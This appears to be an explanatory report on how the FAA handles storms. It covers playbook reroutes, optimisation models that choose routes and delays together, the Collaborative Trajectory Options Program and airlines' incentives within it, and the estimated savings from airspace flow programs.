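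Traffic managers can change a flight plan before takeoff with a tool called pre-departure reroute. In February 2018 the FAA disabled it at all en route centers after a problem at the Washington center. *TMU Pre-departure Reroute (PDRR) Disabled* (Hogan, 2018) reported that a manager had amended a flight with a coded departure route. The revised strip, which the tower uses to issue the clearance, showed the new route but still carried the old code. If the tower controller had read out the code, the pilot would have flown a different route from the one in the FAA's computers. By 2021 the FAA's order listed pre-departure reroutes as a traffic management initiative, along with a counterpart for aircraft in the air.

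The centers' software can also cause problems by automatically changing part of a flight plan to match local routes. Managers therefore mark a *protected segment*, which the software does not change. On a flight from Wilmington, North Carolina, to Detroit, for example, they might protect only the stretch from LEONI to DJB.

While a play is active, centers report on its effects and on whether they still need it. The Command Center can change the routes but must coordinate the changes with the affected facilities and put them in the advisory. A play ends at the time stated in the advisory unless the Command Center extends it or cancels it early. After a cancellation, aircraft stay on their existing routes unless controllers issue new ones, so some flights keep flying the detour after the storm has cleared.

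### How well software can predict a reroute

If an airline knew hours ahead which play the FAA would use, it could plan fuel and crew schedules around it. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues, mostly at Boeing, built a system to predict this from weather forecasts. They noticed that the Command Center reused some advisory names many times with little change to the contents, probably because managers relied on the playbook. They could therefore predict whether a familiar advisory was likely to be issued again without having to predict the exact route.

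Reroute advisories appeared on 16% of days in the study's two-year sample. The FAA probably uses plays more often than that nationally, because the chart of the sample covers only the four most frequent advisory names and the study left out reroutes for traffic volume and military activity.

The system used four weather measures from a global forecast, including the moisture in the air and the energy available for storms, to estimate whether a reroute would be in force in each 15-minute period. One version made a prediction for each center and another for each advisory name. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues reported mean accuracy above 90%, but high accuracy is easy to reach when reroutes are rare. For example, an advisory that lasts two hours and appears on 16% of days is in force a little over 1% of the time, so software that never predicted it would be right almost 99% of the time.

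To address this difficulty, the researchers devised a score that gives credit for detecting a reroute even if the predicted hours are somewhat off. They also added synthetic examples of reroutes because real ones were scarce. They apparently did this before setting aside the test data, so the tests may have included artificial cases that closely resembled those used to train the system. Scores were highest for the Salt Lake City center and lowest for Miami, and the researchers hadn't investigated why some were low. The system also couldn't identify which flights a reroute would affect. A trial on a later storm season, with no synthetic cases, would be much better evidence.

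In 2025, the joint FAA and airline team led by Williams and Vital was working on a simpler aid for dispatchers, who have to read numerous advisories and severe weather statements during each summer shift to choose a route for every flight. The team was studying whether software could use those statements to list suitable playbook and coded routes with each flight's paperwork. It reviewed statements from ten centers and found that facilities wrote them in significantly different ways, which makes automation harder.

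### Where a fixed catalogue falls short

A storm can close routes in more combinations than anyone can prepare for. The 2025 playbook lists six arrivals into Atlanta and has six plays for closing them. Four plays cover a single arrival and two cover a pair, though six arrivals can form 15 pairs. The two pairs covered appear to be neighbors, which a storm is most likely to block together. If a storm closes a different pair, managers have to adapt a play or write new routes. The 2011 Washington advisory used an adapted play and had "MODIFIED" in its name.

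Managers often reuse advisories with few changes, which suggests that the catalogue often fits well enough. But they might also choose a familiar play that fits poorly because they are short of time, and it's impossible to tell from the names alone which happened.

FAA centers have a duty to favor and accept diverted flights, but a center that cannot use a play must tell the Command Center. The play then stays out of use until someone fixes the problem or the FAA deletes the route. In August 2026 the FAA's *System Operations Services (AJR) Realignment Overview* (2026) announced that the centers' traffic management units would move into System Operations, to make their work more consistent and tie local decisions more closely to national ones.

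The FAA does not control Canadian centers. In an older planning guide, it told managers to allow extra time for routes through the Toronto and Montreal centers, which had to consult their own control areas before accepting more traffic. Some current plays include an alternative that avoids Canada. For example, BOS NO JFUND 1, a play for flights to Boston, routes traffic from the Minneapolis center through Canada but also lists a route marked "NO CANADA."

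Some aircraft can't fly a coded route, which may require long-range radio or area navigation equipment, or an overflight permit if it crosses another country. Williams and Vital's team found that some crews misunderstood what counted as "overwater" on routes off the East Coast. Those routes stayed within 162 nautical miles of the shore, which is inside most operators' limits, so crews may have been turning down routes they could have flown.

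Lack of fuel can prevent an aircraft from flying a reroute. An aircraft at the gate may already be too heavy to take on more fuel, and if an aircraft in the air doesn't have enough for the new route, the crew has to ask to stay on the old one or land somewhere else.

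## Longer routes against waiting and overloaded sectors

Waiting for a slot may be better than flying a playbook route, even when a flight has enough fuel for the detour. A reroute replaces waiting on the ground with extra flying, and it adds work for controllers whose sectors the flight would not otherwise have crossed. The airline pays for the waiting and the flying but not for the controllers' extra work, so if every airline picks the cheaper option for each flight, the sectors along the detour can end up with too many aircraft.

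### What a minute costs

A minute in the air costs an airline more than a minute at the gate, mainly because the engines are burning fuel. Zhu and Wei (2019), in *A Strong Formulation for Stochastic Multiple Constrained Resources Air Traffic Flow Management*, assumed a ratio of two to one to test their method.

Airlines could supply better figures but are reluctant to reveal their costs because competitors could use them, according to *Evaluating Delay Cost Functions with Airline Actions in Airspace Flow Programs* (Bloem and Huang, 2011). Outsiders therefore have to make their own estimates. One estimate that Bloem and Huang examined came from a European study that other researchers adapted to the United States. It adds up the fuel, crew, maintenance and passenger costs of each minute of delay for each type of aircraft.

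Even an accurate average cost of delay would be wrong for many flights. A 20-minute delay may cost little if the aircraft then parks for the night, but a lot if 40 passengers miss their last connection.

The burden on controllers, by contrast, depends on how busy they already are. The 17 aircraft in the earlier workload example took up about 69% of the controller's time, before any work on conflicts. An eighteenth adds about 3.5 percentage points in routine tasks and hand-offs. If the controller also has to give one pilot a new route by radio, that takes another 45 seconds, or 7.5 points. The sector is then at the 80% limit, with no time left to deal with conflicts. The same aircraft would hardly matter in a sector with five others. A limit on each sector therefore makes more sense than a fixed penalty for each extra aircraft.

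### Five flights and one detour

Suppose five flights are due to cross stormy airspace, and an airspace flow program delays them by 30, 45, 50, 60 and 80 minutes. Each could instead leave on time and fly a detour that adds 20 minutes. If a minute in the air costs twice as much as a minute on the ground, the detour costs as much as a 40-minute ground delay, so it is cheaper for the four flights with longer delays. The table gives all costs in ground minutes.

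| Cost of waiting | Cost of the detour | Saving from the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | –10 |
| 45 | 40 | 5 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 |

Four of the five flights would do better on the detour, but suppose one sector along it has room for only two more aircraft. Sending the flights with the 60- and 80-minute delays saves the equivalent of 60 ground minutes. Sending the other two as well would save only 15 more and put the sector two aircraft over its limit.

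The saving also depends on which flights get the two places. If the flights with the 45- and 50-minute delays file first and take both, the saving is 15 minutes instead of 60.

A flight can also wait briefly and then take the detour. If the sector has room again five minutes later, the flight with the 50-minute delay can leave then and fly the longer route. Its total delay would be 45 minutes, five less than if it waited for its slot.

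The results depend heavily on the cost ratio. If an air minute costs three times as much as a ground minute, the detour costs as much as 60 ground minutes, and only the flight with the 80-minute delay gains from it. The sector then has room for every flight that would use it. At a ratio of 1.5, the detour costs as much as 30 ground minutes, and the same four flights gain from it, but each gains more.

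The example also assumes fixed delays, but in a real program flights can move up when others ahead of them leave the queue. If that cuts a flight's delay from 45 minutes to 35, an airline that has already filed the longer route would gain nothing by flying it.

The FAA can discourage detours by running a second program in the airspace that receives the traffic. If flights on the detour had to wait 25 minutes for a slot there, the detour would be equivalent to 65 minutes of ground delay, and only the flight with the 80-minute delay would take it.

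### Where the diverted traffic goes

Flights could avoid FCAA05, on the route through the Cleveland center, by going south through FCAA08. Robinson and colleagues reported that the FAA commonly had to run programs for both areas on the same day in 2007, often because traffic had routed out of one area and into the other.

This probably explains the unexpectedly heavy traffic through FCAA08 on 27 June 2007, when storms left very little usable airspace around FCAA05.

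The researchers inferred this from the position of the storms and the number of aircraft crossing each boundary, without tracking individual flights from one area to the other. Their weather model may instead have overestimated how much the storms blocked the southern routes. But in their tests, this was the only day and boundary for which the model's traffic estimates stayed too low for hours, and a general flaw would probably have appeared elsewhere too.

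High traffic at the boundary also doesn't prove that any sector behind it was overloaded. FCAA08 is a long line, so the extra flights may have been spread over many sectors. Martin's count from 27 July 2006 is better evidence of what can happen to one sector. A detour that day raised traffic in a Minneapolis sector to about five times its usual level.

Diverted traffic can also shift the delay to departing flights, as it did when arrivals avoiding storms took over New York's departure routes.

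By late 2008, a joint FAA and airline team was considering smaller programs that would overlap part of a larger one and have their own rates. Managers could use a smaller program to limit traffic where detours meet, without reducing the flow along the whole boundary.

### Choosing routes and delays together

The best plan for five flights and one detour is easy to find by hand, but a real storm may affect hundreds of flights, with different routes through sectors whose capacity keeps changing. Researchers treat this as an optimization problem, looking for the lowest-cost combination of routes and delays that keeps every sector within its capacity in every period.

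For each flight, let *r* be the extra cost of its route, *g* the minutes it waits on the ground and *a* the minutes it spends holding in the air. If an air minute costs as much as *k* ground minutes, the goal is to:

minimize the sum, over all flights, of *r* + *g* + *ka*

In the five-flight example, *k* is 2. A flight that takes the detour has *r* = 40 and no delay, while a flight that waits 50 minutes for its slot has *g* = 50 and no detour.

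Each sector *s* has a limit in each period *t*:

*n*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *M*(*s*, *t*)

Here *n* is the number of flights entering the sector and *M* is the number it can accept. To count the entries, researchers give each flight a variable *w*, which is 1 if the flight has entered the sector by the end of the period and 0 if it hasn't. For a flight that enters in the third of five periods, *w* runs 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The change from one period to the next is 1 only when the flight enters, so:

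*n*(*s*, *t*) = the sum, over all flights, of *w*(*s*, *t*) − *w*(*s*, *t* − 1)

To keep the plan realistic, each flight must also take exactly one route, *w* can't go back from 1 to 0, and a flight can't enter its next sector before it has had time to fly there.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Sarah Stock Patterson introduced this formulation in 1998. Their version allowed planners to delay flights but not to change routes or sectors. Beiser, Hecher and colleagues (2026) note in *Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* that even this version is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. Bertsimas, Guglielmo Lulli and Amedeo Odoni developed the approach further in 2011, and Zhu and Wei based models with a choice of routes and uncertain capacity on both papers.

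Recording entry times indirectly, through the variable *w*, can make the problem much easier to solve. A computer can quickly solve a simplified version that allows fractions, such as half a flight on each of two routes. Usually somebody then has to turn the fractions into a plan that aircraft can fly, which can take a long time. In Zhu and Wei's test, every solution to the simplified version already consisted of whole flights.

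The plan with the lowest total cost may be very unfair to a few flights. To address this, Fearing and Barnhart (2010), in *Evaluating Air Traffic Flow Management in a Collaborative Decision-Making Environment*, used a formula that penalizes each further period of delay more heavily once a flight's delay exceeds what it would have had under first-scheduled, first-served rules. If that limit is four periods and each further period counts twice as much as the one before, a delay of six periods counts as 4 + 2 + 4 = 10 instead of 6. A steeper increase protects individual flights better but usually raises the total delay.

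A model can prevent overloads only in airspace whose capacity limits it includes. Fearing and Barnhart treated capacity as infinite wherever no program was in force. If a model with a choice of routes did the same, it could route any number of flights through a quiet sector next to the storm without penalty.

### When the capacity is uncertain

The model so far assumes that managers know each sector's capacity in advance. During storms they have only a forecast, so they may want to put off some decisions.

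Suppose a flight has an 80-minute delay, but there is an even chance that the storm will clear early and cut the delay to 20 minutes. Waiting for the slot takes 50 minutes on average, and the detour adds 40. If managers will know in 15 minutes whether the storm is clearing, the flight can wait until then to choose. Half the time, it leaves on its normal route after 20 minutes. The other half, it takes the detour after 15 minutes on the ground, for a total of 55 minutes. The average is 37.5 minutes, which is better than either choice made at the start, as long as the detour still has room.

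Zhu and Wei tested this idea on a case based on 15 July 2016, when storms affected the southern part of the Washington center and Newark airport. The case included 890 flights with 1,368 possible routes in total, so most flights had only one or two. In three scenarios, capacity returned to normal after one hour, two and a half hours or four hours.

They compared three ways of planning. In the first, managers fix each flight's route and takeoff time in advance, and flights have to hold in the air if capacity turns out to be too low. In the second, managers make that decision at each flight's scheduled departure time. In the third, they can keep revising it until the flight takes off. The table shows the average cost of each across the three scenarios, converted into hours of ground delay, and the cost with a perfect forecast.

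| When managers decide | Delays only | Delays and reroutes |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | 102 | 42 |
| At scheduled departure | 83 | 39 |
| Any time before takeoff | 76 | 37 |
| With a perfect forecast | 72 | 32 |

Rerouting made the biggest difference, cutting the cost of the plan made in advance by 59%. Keeping decisions open saved 26% without reroutes and 11% with them. The last step, from deciding at scheduled departure to revising until takeoff, saved only about 3% when flights could change routes. Airlines might willingly give up that saving to know their departure times sooner, and Zhu and Wei considered predictability the main advantage of deciding at scheduled departure.

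The averages hide a serious risk for controllers. With delays only, the advance plan led to 51 hours of holding in the air if capacity took four hours to recover, a scenario with about a 30% probability. The model allows this because it weights holding twice as heavily as ground delay and leaves out the controllers' work of keeping the circling aircraft apart. With reroutes, the holding fell to less than ten hours.

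The estimated saving from rerouting is probably too high. The model limits traffic only at Newark and in three large areas, one of which can admit 44 to 50 flights every 15 minutes. It doesn't check traffic in the individual sectors inside those areas or elsewhere along the new routes. The results also come from a single day, and the researchers called them preliminary.

A laptop solved every version in less than 40 seconds, which is fast enough to use while planning for a storm. The new model took about 13 seconds to compute the most flexible plan without reroutes, while an earlier model by the same researchers and two colleagues took more than ten minutes. Versions that grouped flights into streams once the flights reached the first constrained area were usually even faster.

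### From 100 flights to 31,622

Planners can also change the sectors themselves, an option described in two papers from 2026. Splitting a sector between two teams of controllers can raise the number of aircraft it can handle. Beiser and colleagues combined this with delays and reroutes, and used answer set programming to find a plan. In this method, the programmer writes the rules for a valid plan and the order of priorities, and a general-purpose program searches for the best valid plan.

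Avoiding sector overload takes priority over reducing arrival delay, so no reduction in delay can justify a plan that overloads a sector. In the five-flight example, this rule excludes the plan that sends all four flights on the detour.

They tested the method on 200 small invented cases with 10 to 100 flights, and stopped each calculation after 30 minutes. They compared it with a standard integer programming model, which could delay and reroute flights but not change the sectors, and with a simulation of CASA, the European slot system, which delays flights first-planned, first-served. The figures are averages per case, and "overload" is the total number of excess aircraft across all sectors and periods.

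| Method | Remaining overload | Arrival delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 92 | 0 |
| Simulated CASA | 0 | 2,353 |
| Integer programming | 49 | 129 |
| Answer set programming, short delays only | 30 | 82 |
| Answer set programming, delays of any length | 23 | 211 |

Only the simulated CASA removed all the overload, but its delays came to about 43 hours per flight. The other methods produced far less delay, partly because, on average, they left too many aircraft in some sectors when time ran out. The simulated delays are far longer than any real ones because each sector outside the airports could hold only one aircraft at a time and the model used periods of an hour.

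When the program chose from a list of up to four routes for each flight, the remaining overload averaged 51 across all the versions tested. Allowing any route raised this to 104, worse than taking no action, because there were too many possibilities to search in 30 minutes. This is a good reason to prepare a limited set of routes in advance, as the FAA does in its playbook.

A follow-up, *ASPaeroFlow* (Beiser, Hecher and colleagues, 2026), handles much larger cases by solving one overload at a time. The program finds the first overloaded sector and picks up to two flights in it. It then compares a few delays, up to three routes for each flight, and the option of splitting the sector in two. It chooses the best combination and repeats the process until no overloads remain.

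The researchers tried this on 1,889 cases, again with a limit of 30 minutes. The largest case had 31,622 flights. The table shows how many cases each method solved with no overload left. The last column covers 840 large cases in which every sector had half its normal capacity or less.

| Method | All 1,889 cases | 840 low-capacity cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sector splits first, then delays and reroutes | 1,734 | 685 |
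| Splits, delays and reroutes together | 1,717 | 674 |
| Simulated CASA | 1,481 | 448 |
| Delays and reroutes, no splits | 1,440 | 407 |
| Delays only | 1,439 | 411 |
| Integer programming | 263 | 1 |
| Answer set programming on the whole problem | 207 | 3 |

When splitting sectors wasn't enough, the combined method, which considers everything together, produced the better plan more often than the step-by-step method. Of the 1,318 such cases, the combined method did better in 864, the step-by-step method did better in 441, and they tied in 13. But the step-by-step method removed all the overload in slightly more cases, 1,171 against 1,154.

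When the program couldn't split sectors, rerouting made almost no difference to the number of cases solved. Across the large cases, it lowered the average remaining overload by about 8%, but this was within the margin of error. Splitting sectors reduced the overload by about 65% and the arrival delay by 85%. A split also keeps helping later flights, whereas a reroute helps only the flight that takes it.

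These results seem to contradict those of Zhu and Wei, in which reroutes cut costs by more than half. The difference probably comes from where each test had spare capacity. In the 2016 case, storms restricted a few areas and some flights could go around them. Beiser and colleagues reduced capacity by the same percentage everywhere, so a flight leaving one crowded sector often had to enter another. Real storms fall between these two cases, and a detour helps most when the airspace next to the blocked area has spare capacity.

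The benefit of splitting sectors depends on staffing. In the model, a second team is always available when the program splits a sector, and each part can then handle as much traffic as its own team allows. A center short of controllers can't provide that second team. Smaller sectors also mean more hand-offs, which already take up much of a controller's time during storms.

Beiser and colleagues assumed capacity was known in advance and left out weather uncertainty. They also warned that relieving one sector could move congestion to places their model covers only partly, such as the airspace around airports. Zhu and Wei accounted for uncertainty, but only for 890 flights and four constrained places. A manager facing a line of storms over the Northeast would need a model that handles uncertainty on a larger scale.

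### How airlines respond

Fearing and Barnhart pointed out that airlines may undo some of the planned savings when they cancel flights and swap slots after receiving their slots. For example, if a cancellation cuts another flight's delay from 60 minutes to 35, the 20-minute detour planned for that flight is no longer worth flying.

They tested this effect in several steps. An optimization model first assigns the slots. A second model then predicts how each of 15 airlines, grouped with its regional partners, would cancel, swap or delay its flights. This model accounts for missed connections and ensures that enough aircraft of each type end the day at the right airports. The procedure then fills the gaps left by cancellations without making any flight later, and calculates passenger delays. Comparing the plan before and after these steps shows how much of the saving remains.

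The airlines' slot swaps also give clues to what delay costs them. Bloem and Huang tested 17 formulas for the cost of delay against what airlines did with their slots on 34 days between June and August 2006, the first summer of airspace flow programs.

In the earlier slot swap between flights C and E, C's delay rose from 7 to 17 minutes and E's fell from 12 to 2. Total delay can't explain the swap, because it stays at 19 minutes. But the swap makes sense if E is going to the airline's hub and each minute of its delay counts double, because the weighted total then falls from 31 to 21. Under a formula that counts flights more than 15 minutes late, the airline would be expected not to swap, because the count rises from zero to one.

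Bloem and Huang repeated this kind of comparison for seven airlines and nearly 4,300 sets of slots. They compared the cost of each airline's choice with the cost of leaving the flights in their original order, and with the lowest cost possible under the same formula.

Formulas in which the cost jumps when a delay passes a threshold, such as the 15 minutes used in official on-time statistics, fitted best against the original order. Formulas that gave extra weight to flights bound for hubs usually fitted best against the lowest possible cost.

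The evidence for thresholds is weaker than it looks. Many arrangements produce the same number of late flights, so a threshold formula often gives the airline's choice and the original order the same cost. Even with the best formula for each airline, the airline's choice improved on the original order in only 24% to 52% of cases. Most swaps involved only a few flights, and the records left out cases where an airline kept the original order.

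If thresholds do matter to airlines, the benefit of the detour in the five-flight example changes. A flight on the detour arrives 20 minutes late, which counts as late in the official statistics, as a 45-minute wait would. An airline concerned only with those statistics would gain nothing from the detour. If passengers miss their connections after an hour's delay, the detour helps a lot with the 80-minute delay but not with the delays of 45 and 50 minutes.

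Bloem and Huang left out cancellations and flights that routed out of a program. Their results can help predict which flights an airline will protect from delay, but not how long it would hold a flight on the ground to avoid a route that takes 20 minutes longer.

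## How airlines can submit several routes for one flight

An airline can judge better than the FAA whether one of its flights should wait or fly farther, but the FAA's two main measures give airlines little chance to express a preference. An airspace flow program assigns a delay, and an airline that wants to avoid the delay has to find its own route around the airspace. A required reroute puts the flight on a path the FAA has chosen.

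Under the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP), operators tell the FAA which routes a flight could take and how much worse each one is than their preferred route. The FAA's software then assigns the flight a route and a departure time together. Novak (2010) presented the plan to airlines and software suppliers in *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program*, four years before the final version was in service.

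### Adding cost and delay

For each flight, the operator can send a *trajectory options set*, an electronic message that lists possible routes with their altitudes and speeds. Each option has a *relative trajectory cost*, measured in minutes of ground delay. The operator's favorite option normally has a value of 0. If another option has a value of 30, the operator would accept up to 30 more minutes of ground delay to fly its favorite instead.

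The software works out how long the flight would have to wait on the ground for each option, and picks the one with the lowest sum:

adjusted cost = relative trajectory cost + ground delay

Suppose a flight wants to leave at 14:00 and its operator submits three routes:

| Option | Relative cost | Ground delay | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Usual route, near the storms | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2. Moderate detour | 30 | 10 | 40 |
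| 3. Long detour, outside all restrictions | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The flight gets the second option and takes off at 14:10. An airspace flow program would have held the flight for 50 minutes unless the airline had found the detour itself. A required reroute onto the third route would have been as bad for the airline as a 60-minute delay.

The 2014 edition of the FAA order *Facility Operation and Administration*, from the year CTOP went into full service, gives the same rule in words. The software determines the delay for each option and assigns "the most preferred trajectory available." It handles flights one at a time, roughly in the order they were due, as ration by schedule does. Exempt flights, such as those already in the air, get their favorite option first.

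Operators don't have to submit several routes. They can keep filing ordinary flight plans, but then they can't express a preference between route and delay, according to the FAA's advisory circular *Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)* (2014). Novak says the software treats the filed plan as a set with one option, so the flight in the example would wait 50 minutes. If the operator hasn't filed a plan, the software uses early intent or, if there is none, a historical route.

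An operator that lists several routes without costs may do worse than one that lists no routes, because the software then compares only the delays and picks the route with the shortest. In the example it would choose the third route, which is 20 minutes worse for the airline than the second and 10 minutes worse than waiting for the first.

### Notice, time limits and changes

The FAA's circular includes a sample set of seven options for a flight from Denver to Washington Dulles, with relative costs from 0 to 120. The two options with the highest relative costs need 45 minutes' notice, and four of the seven are valid only between certain times. At least one option in every set must have no end time, because otherwise the software might find no solution.

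An operator may need notice to put more fuel on board. In one of Novak's examples, it is 14:05 and a flight is due to leave at 14:40. One of its routes has a relative cost of 40 and no queue, but needs an hour's notice. The flight couldn't leave on that route until 15:05, so the software adds the 25-minute delay, for a total of 65. It selects another route with a total of 60 instead.

Time limits also let an operator show that the cost of a delay jumps at a certain time. For example, it can list the same route twice, with a cost of 15 for takeoffs up to 15:29 and 25 from 15:30 onward. This is useful if a later departure would make passengers miss their connections. The basic formula can't show such a jump because it counts every minute of delay equally.

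The operator must file the route it receives, but until it files, it can send a new set of routes and the software recalculates. It can also swap its flights, which may change their routes as well as their slots. If the destination airport has a ground delay program, the flight keeps that program's departure time and gets its cheapest route.

Managers can also have the software revise the whole program. Every ten minutes, for example, it can compare traffic with capacity and send out new routes and delays wherever the gap exceeds a limit the manager has set. This saves the manager work, but dispatchers may have to plan the same flight more than once.

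### One program for several areas

When an airspace flow program pushes traffic into neighboring airspace, the FAA may need a second program there. A single CTOP can cover both areas, and the software counts a rerouted flight against the capacity of the area it enters.

For a north–south line of storms, the FAA suggests three flow constrained areas: one at the storms, one for traffic passing to the north and one for traffic passing to the south. It also suggests an area for each of an airport's four arrival gates, or for each of the four western departure fixes out of New York. A manager can limit the number of flights entering an area in each 15-minute period or, if the area has a volume, the number inside it at once. Limiting the number inside is closer to what a controller can handle.

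Accounts differ on whether a route that crosses two of these areas has to fit within the capacity of both. According to Novak's briefing, it does. Estes and Ball (2019), in *Alternative Resource Allocation Mechanisms for the Collaborative Trajectory Options Program (CTOP)*, describe a basic version in which the flight needs a slot only in the first area it reaches, so managers have to set that area's rate low enough to protect the second.

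Setting the rates is harder than for an airspace flow program, partly because there are more of them. A four-hour program with one area needs 16 quarter-hourly rates, while one with five areas needs 80. The rates also affect one another, because delays in one area lead flights to switch to another, which changes the traffic pattern the managers chose the rates for. Suppose 60 flights an hour are due through a central area and 20 through a southern one, and managers set rates of 40 and 30. Delays build up in the central area until ten flights an hour switch to the southern one and fill it. If more switch, the flights that had always planned to go south have to wait too.

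Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Stochastic and Simulation-based Models for Setting Flow Rates in Collaborative Trajectory Options*, call this demand shift. The usual remedy was to recalculate the rates whenever demand changed. But standard optimization models create only enough slots to meet demand. If no flight's first-choice route uses the southern area, such a model may set that area's rate at zero even in clear weather, so no flight can switch to it.

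Another difficulty is that flights passing through one area may go on to different places. One model, which the researchers had considered the best match for the FAA's software, does not track individual routes and assumes that a fixed share of each period's flights goes on to each destination. Zhu and colleagues tested it on the Newark and Washington storm case from July 2016. Of the flights due through one area at 20:45 UTC, 23% were going to Newark, compared with 7% of those due at 21:00. Holding flights for 15 minutes could therefore lower the model's count of traffic to crowded Newark, even though the same flights were still going there. The model held nine flights at 20:45, while a model that tracked their paths held none. The fixed-share model's plan also cost about 5% more overall.

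The researchers solved this by giving each path its own flow constrained area, with a filter to exclude other flights. This is more precise, but it multiplies the number of rates to set.

They also tried choosing rates by simulation, which avoids the problem of demand shift because it runs the actual allocation rules each time. A manager needs an answer in about five minutes, which is too little time to test many combinations. They therefore started by simulating artificially heavy demand everywhere to estimate the most each area could accept. Then they made small changes to the rates and kept those that helped. They called the results very encouraging, but tested the method on only one storm.

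### Why the FAA has used it so little

In 2010 the FAA expected to deploy CTOP in the fall of 2011, but it didn't deploy the first version until 2013. CTOP became part of the main traffic flow system in 2014. In 2019, Estes and Ball wrote that it had received "limited use" and had not lived up to its potential. Some researchers still expected it to replace airspace flow programs eventually, but the Command Center ran hundreds of those programs between 2018 and 2022.

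Estes and Ball suggested two reasons. CTOP is so flexible and complex that applying it takes the FAA and airlines a lot of work, and nobody had made a clear case for its benefits in particular settings.

Much of that work was foreseeable. A speaker for the airlines at Novak's event described dispatchers whose software could calculate only one route at a time, and who would have to compare the results by hand. Many systems counted only flying time and fuel, so a dispatcher had no ready way to convert connecting passengers, crew hours or the state of the taxiways into a relative cost. FAA speakers asked whether operators could express their preferences at all, given so many possible routes and such unpredictable weather.

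Many private operators filed flight plans through Flight Service and DUATS, which could not send a set of options or receive the result, and the FAA had no plans to build an interface for them. NBAA had surveyed more than 400 people in business aviation, mostly from large flight departments. Over 90% had no dispatchers and left flight planning to the pilots, and over 60% didn't know about reroutes or other constraints before they filed.

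The program seems to help even when only some flights take part. In a simulation of airport arrivals published in 2018, moving some traffic from the west onto other routes substantially reduced ground delay for arrivals from that direction once at least half of the flights submitted options. The airport also met its target landing rate. But taking part requires an airline to buy new software, and it has little reason to do so for a program the FAA rarely runs. The FAA, in turn, has less reason to run the program if few airlines submit options.

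### Reasons to hide a route

Estes and Ball showed that submitting a set of options can disadvantage an operator, although the FAA wrote in its circular that "there is never a disadvantage" to doing so.

Suppose an airline has two flights due at the boundary. The first is due at 15:00 and has a slot at 15:50, and the second is due at 15:20 and has a slot at 16:20. The first flight could avoid the area by a detour with a relative cost of 40. If the airline declares the detour, the software sends the first flight that way and releases its slot. Every flight behind it moves up one place, which saves the second flight perhaps five minutes.

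If the airline hides the detour, the first flight keeps the 15:50 slot. The airline can then give that slot to the second flight, cutting that flight's delay from 60 minutes to 30, and still send the first flight around the storms. Airlines do the same in airspace flow programs when they swap flights before routing one out of the program. Hiding the detour also deprives the FAA of the information that CTOP was meant to collect.

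Estes and Ball found a second flaw, which can occur even when every operator is honest and managers set the right rate. The software chooses the best option for each flight without considering the flights behind it. In their model, flights arrive at a rate of *R* per minute, the storm leaves a fraction *a* of the capacity, and every flight has a detour with relative cost *g*. The cost to the *k*th flight is the smaller of its delay and the detour:

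cost = the smaller of (1 − *a*)*k*/(*aR*) and *g*

If a flight arrives every two minutes and the storm leaves two-thirds of the capacity, each flight waits a minute longer than the one before. If a detour is equivalent to 40 minutes of delay, no flight takes it until the 40th. After that, the queue stays at 40 minutes, and each flight either waits or takes the detour. For 100 flights, the total is 3,200 minutes, counting each detour as 40, compared with 5,000 without detours.

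But if every third flight took the detour from the beginning, the queue would never form. The 33 detours would add 1,320 minutes, and the other flights would hardly wait. The savings depend on a long, steady loss of capacity and on persuading the third flight's airline to accept an extra 40 minutes when the flight could have left almost on time. Estes and Ball proposed changing the allocation to count the benefit to flights further back in the queue. In their simulations, the changes lowered delay costs and gave airlines more reason to declare their routes.

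### Route options for departures

Traffic managers can also use a set of options without running a CTOP. In 2025, United Airlines proposed showing them the alternative routes that its dispatchers had already approved for each departing flight. The routes would appear in the FAA software window where managers change flight plans. If a departure fix closed, a manager could see which waiting flights could take another route and quickly assign it.

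This approach requires much less of everyone. The FAA doesn't have to set rates for several areas, and a person rather than an algorithm chooses the flight. It also addresses a weakness of playbook and coded routes, which is that a manager who picks one may not know whether the aircraft has enough fuel or the right equipment. United wanted to combine the options with the pre-departure reroute tool, but thought the information would help managers even without the tool.

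It is unclear whether the FAA had adopted United's plan by the 2026 season. The FAA's *Traffic Management System*, part of its current order, still has a section on CTOP, and the FAA's *Trajectory-Based Operations (TBO)* lists trajectory options sets among the data that facilities and operators should share. The FAA also lists the 2014 circular as active. The Command Center is therefore still allowed to run a CTOP, but these documents do not show whether it does so regularly.

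*Iterative Negotiation and Oversight* (2025) proposes a version of the program in which each en route center would suggest the combination of routes that best relieves its own congestion, then negotiate with the other centers under a regulator's supervision. Centers could share less information than a central program needs. But to protect its own sectors, a center might try to turn away diverted traffic, which the FAA's current rules don't allow, so the system would depend heavily on the regulator's supervision.

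## What airspace flow programs have saved and who bears the delay

The FAA has used airspace flow programs for two decades but has rarely used the more flexible CTOP. One reason may be that the programs looked successful almost immediately. *Reducing Flight Delays Through Better Traffic Management* (Sud, Tanino and colleagues, 2009) estimated that they brought airlines and passengers almost $190 million in benefits in 2006 and 2007. The programs had cost less than $5 million to design and develop.

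The FAA used the programs on 43 days in those two years, according to *Airspace Flow Programs (AFPs)*, a page from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. The page gives a smaller saving of about $118 million, which covers only the costs of airlines and other flight operators. The difference of about $72 million is presumably the value of passengers' time. Using the larger figure, the programs saved about $4.4 million per day of use.

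After the first summer, the FAA said delays on bad-weather days at major Northeast airports had fallen by 9% from the year before, a reduction it valued at about $100 million a year. AIN's *Expanded FAA program targets weather delays* reports the 9% figure but also quotes the FAA's administrator, Marion Blakey, as claiming a 21% reduction, after 36 programs on 19 days from June through August. The article doesn't define either percentage. They can't both measure the same thing, and may cover different airports or days.

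According to AviationPros, the FAA estimated first-year savings of $27 million for airlines and 1.1 million minutes of delay from adaptive compression, the software that refills unused slots. That is about $25 a minute. Much of the saving probably came from ground delay programs, since the announcement mainly describes airport arrival slots. It may also overlap with the $190 million, because refilled slots would have improved the apparent results of the 2007 airspace flow programs too.

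### Estimating a day without the program

Nobody can observe how a storm day would have gone without a program, so analysts have to estimate it. They can compare the day with earlier days that had similar weather or simulate the same day under different rules.

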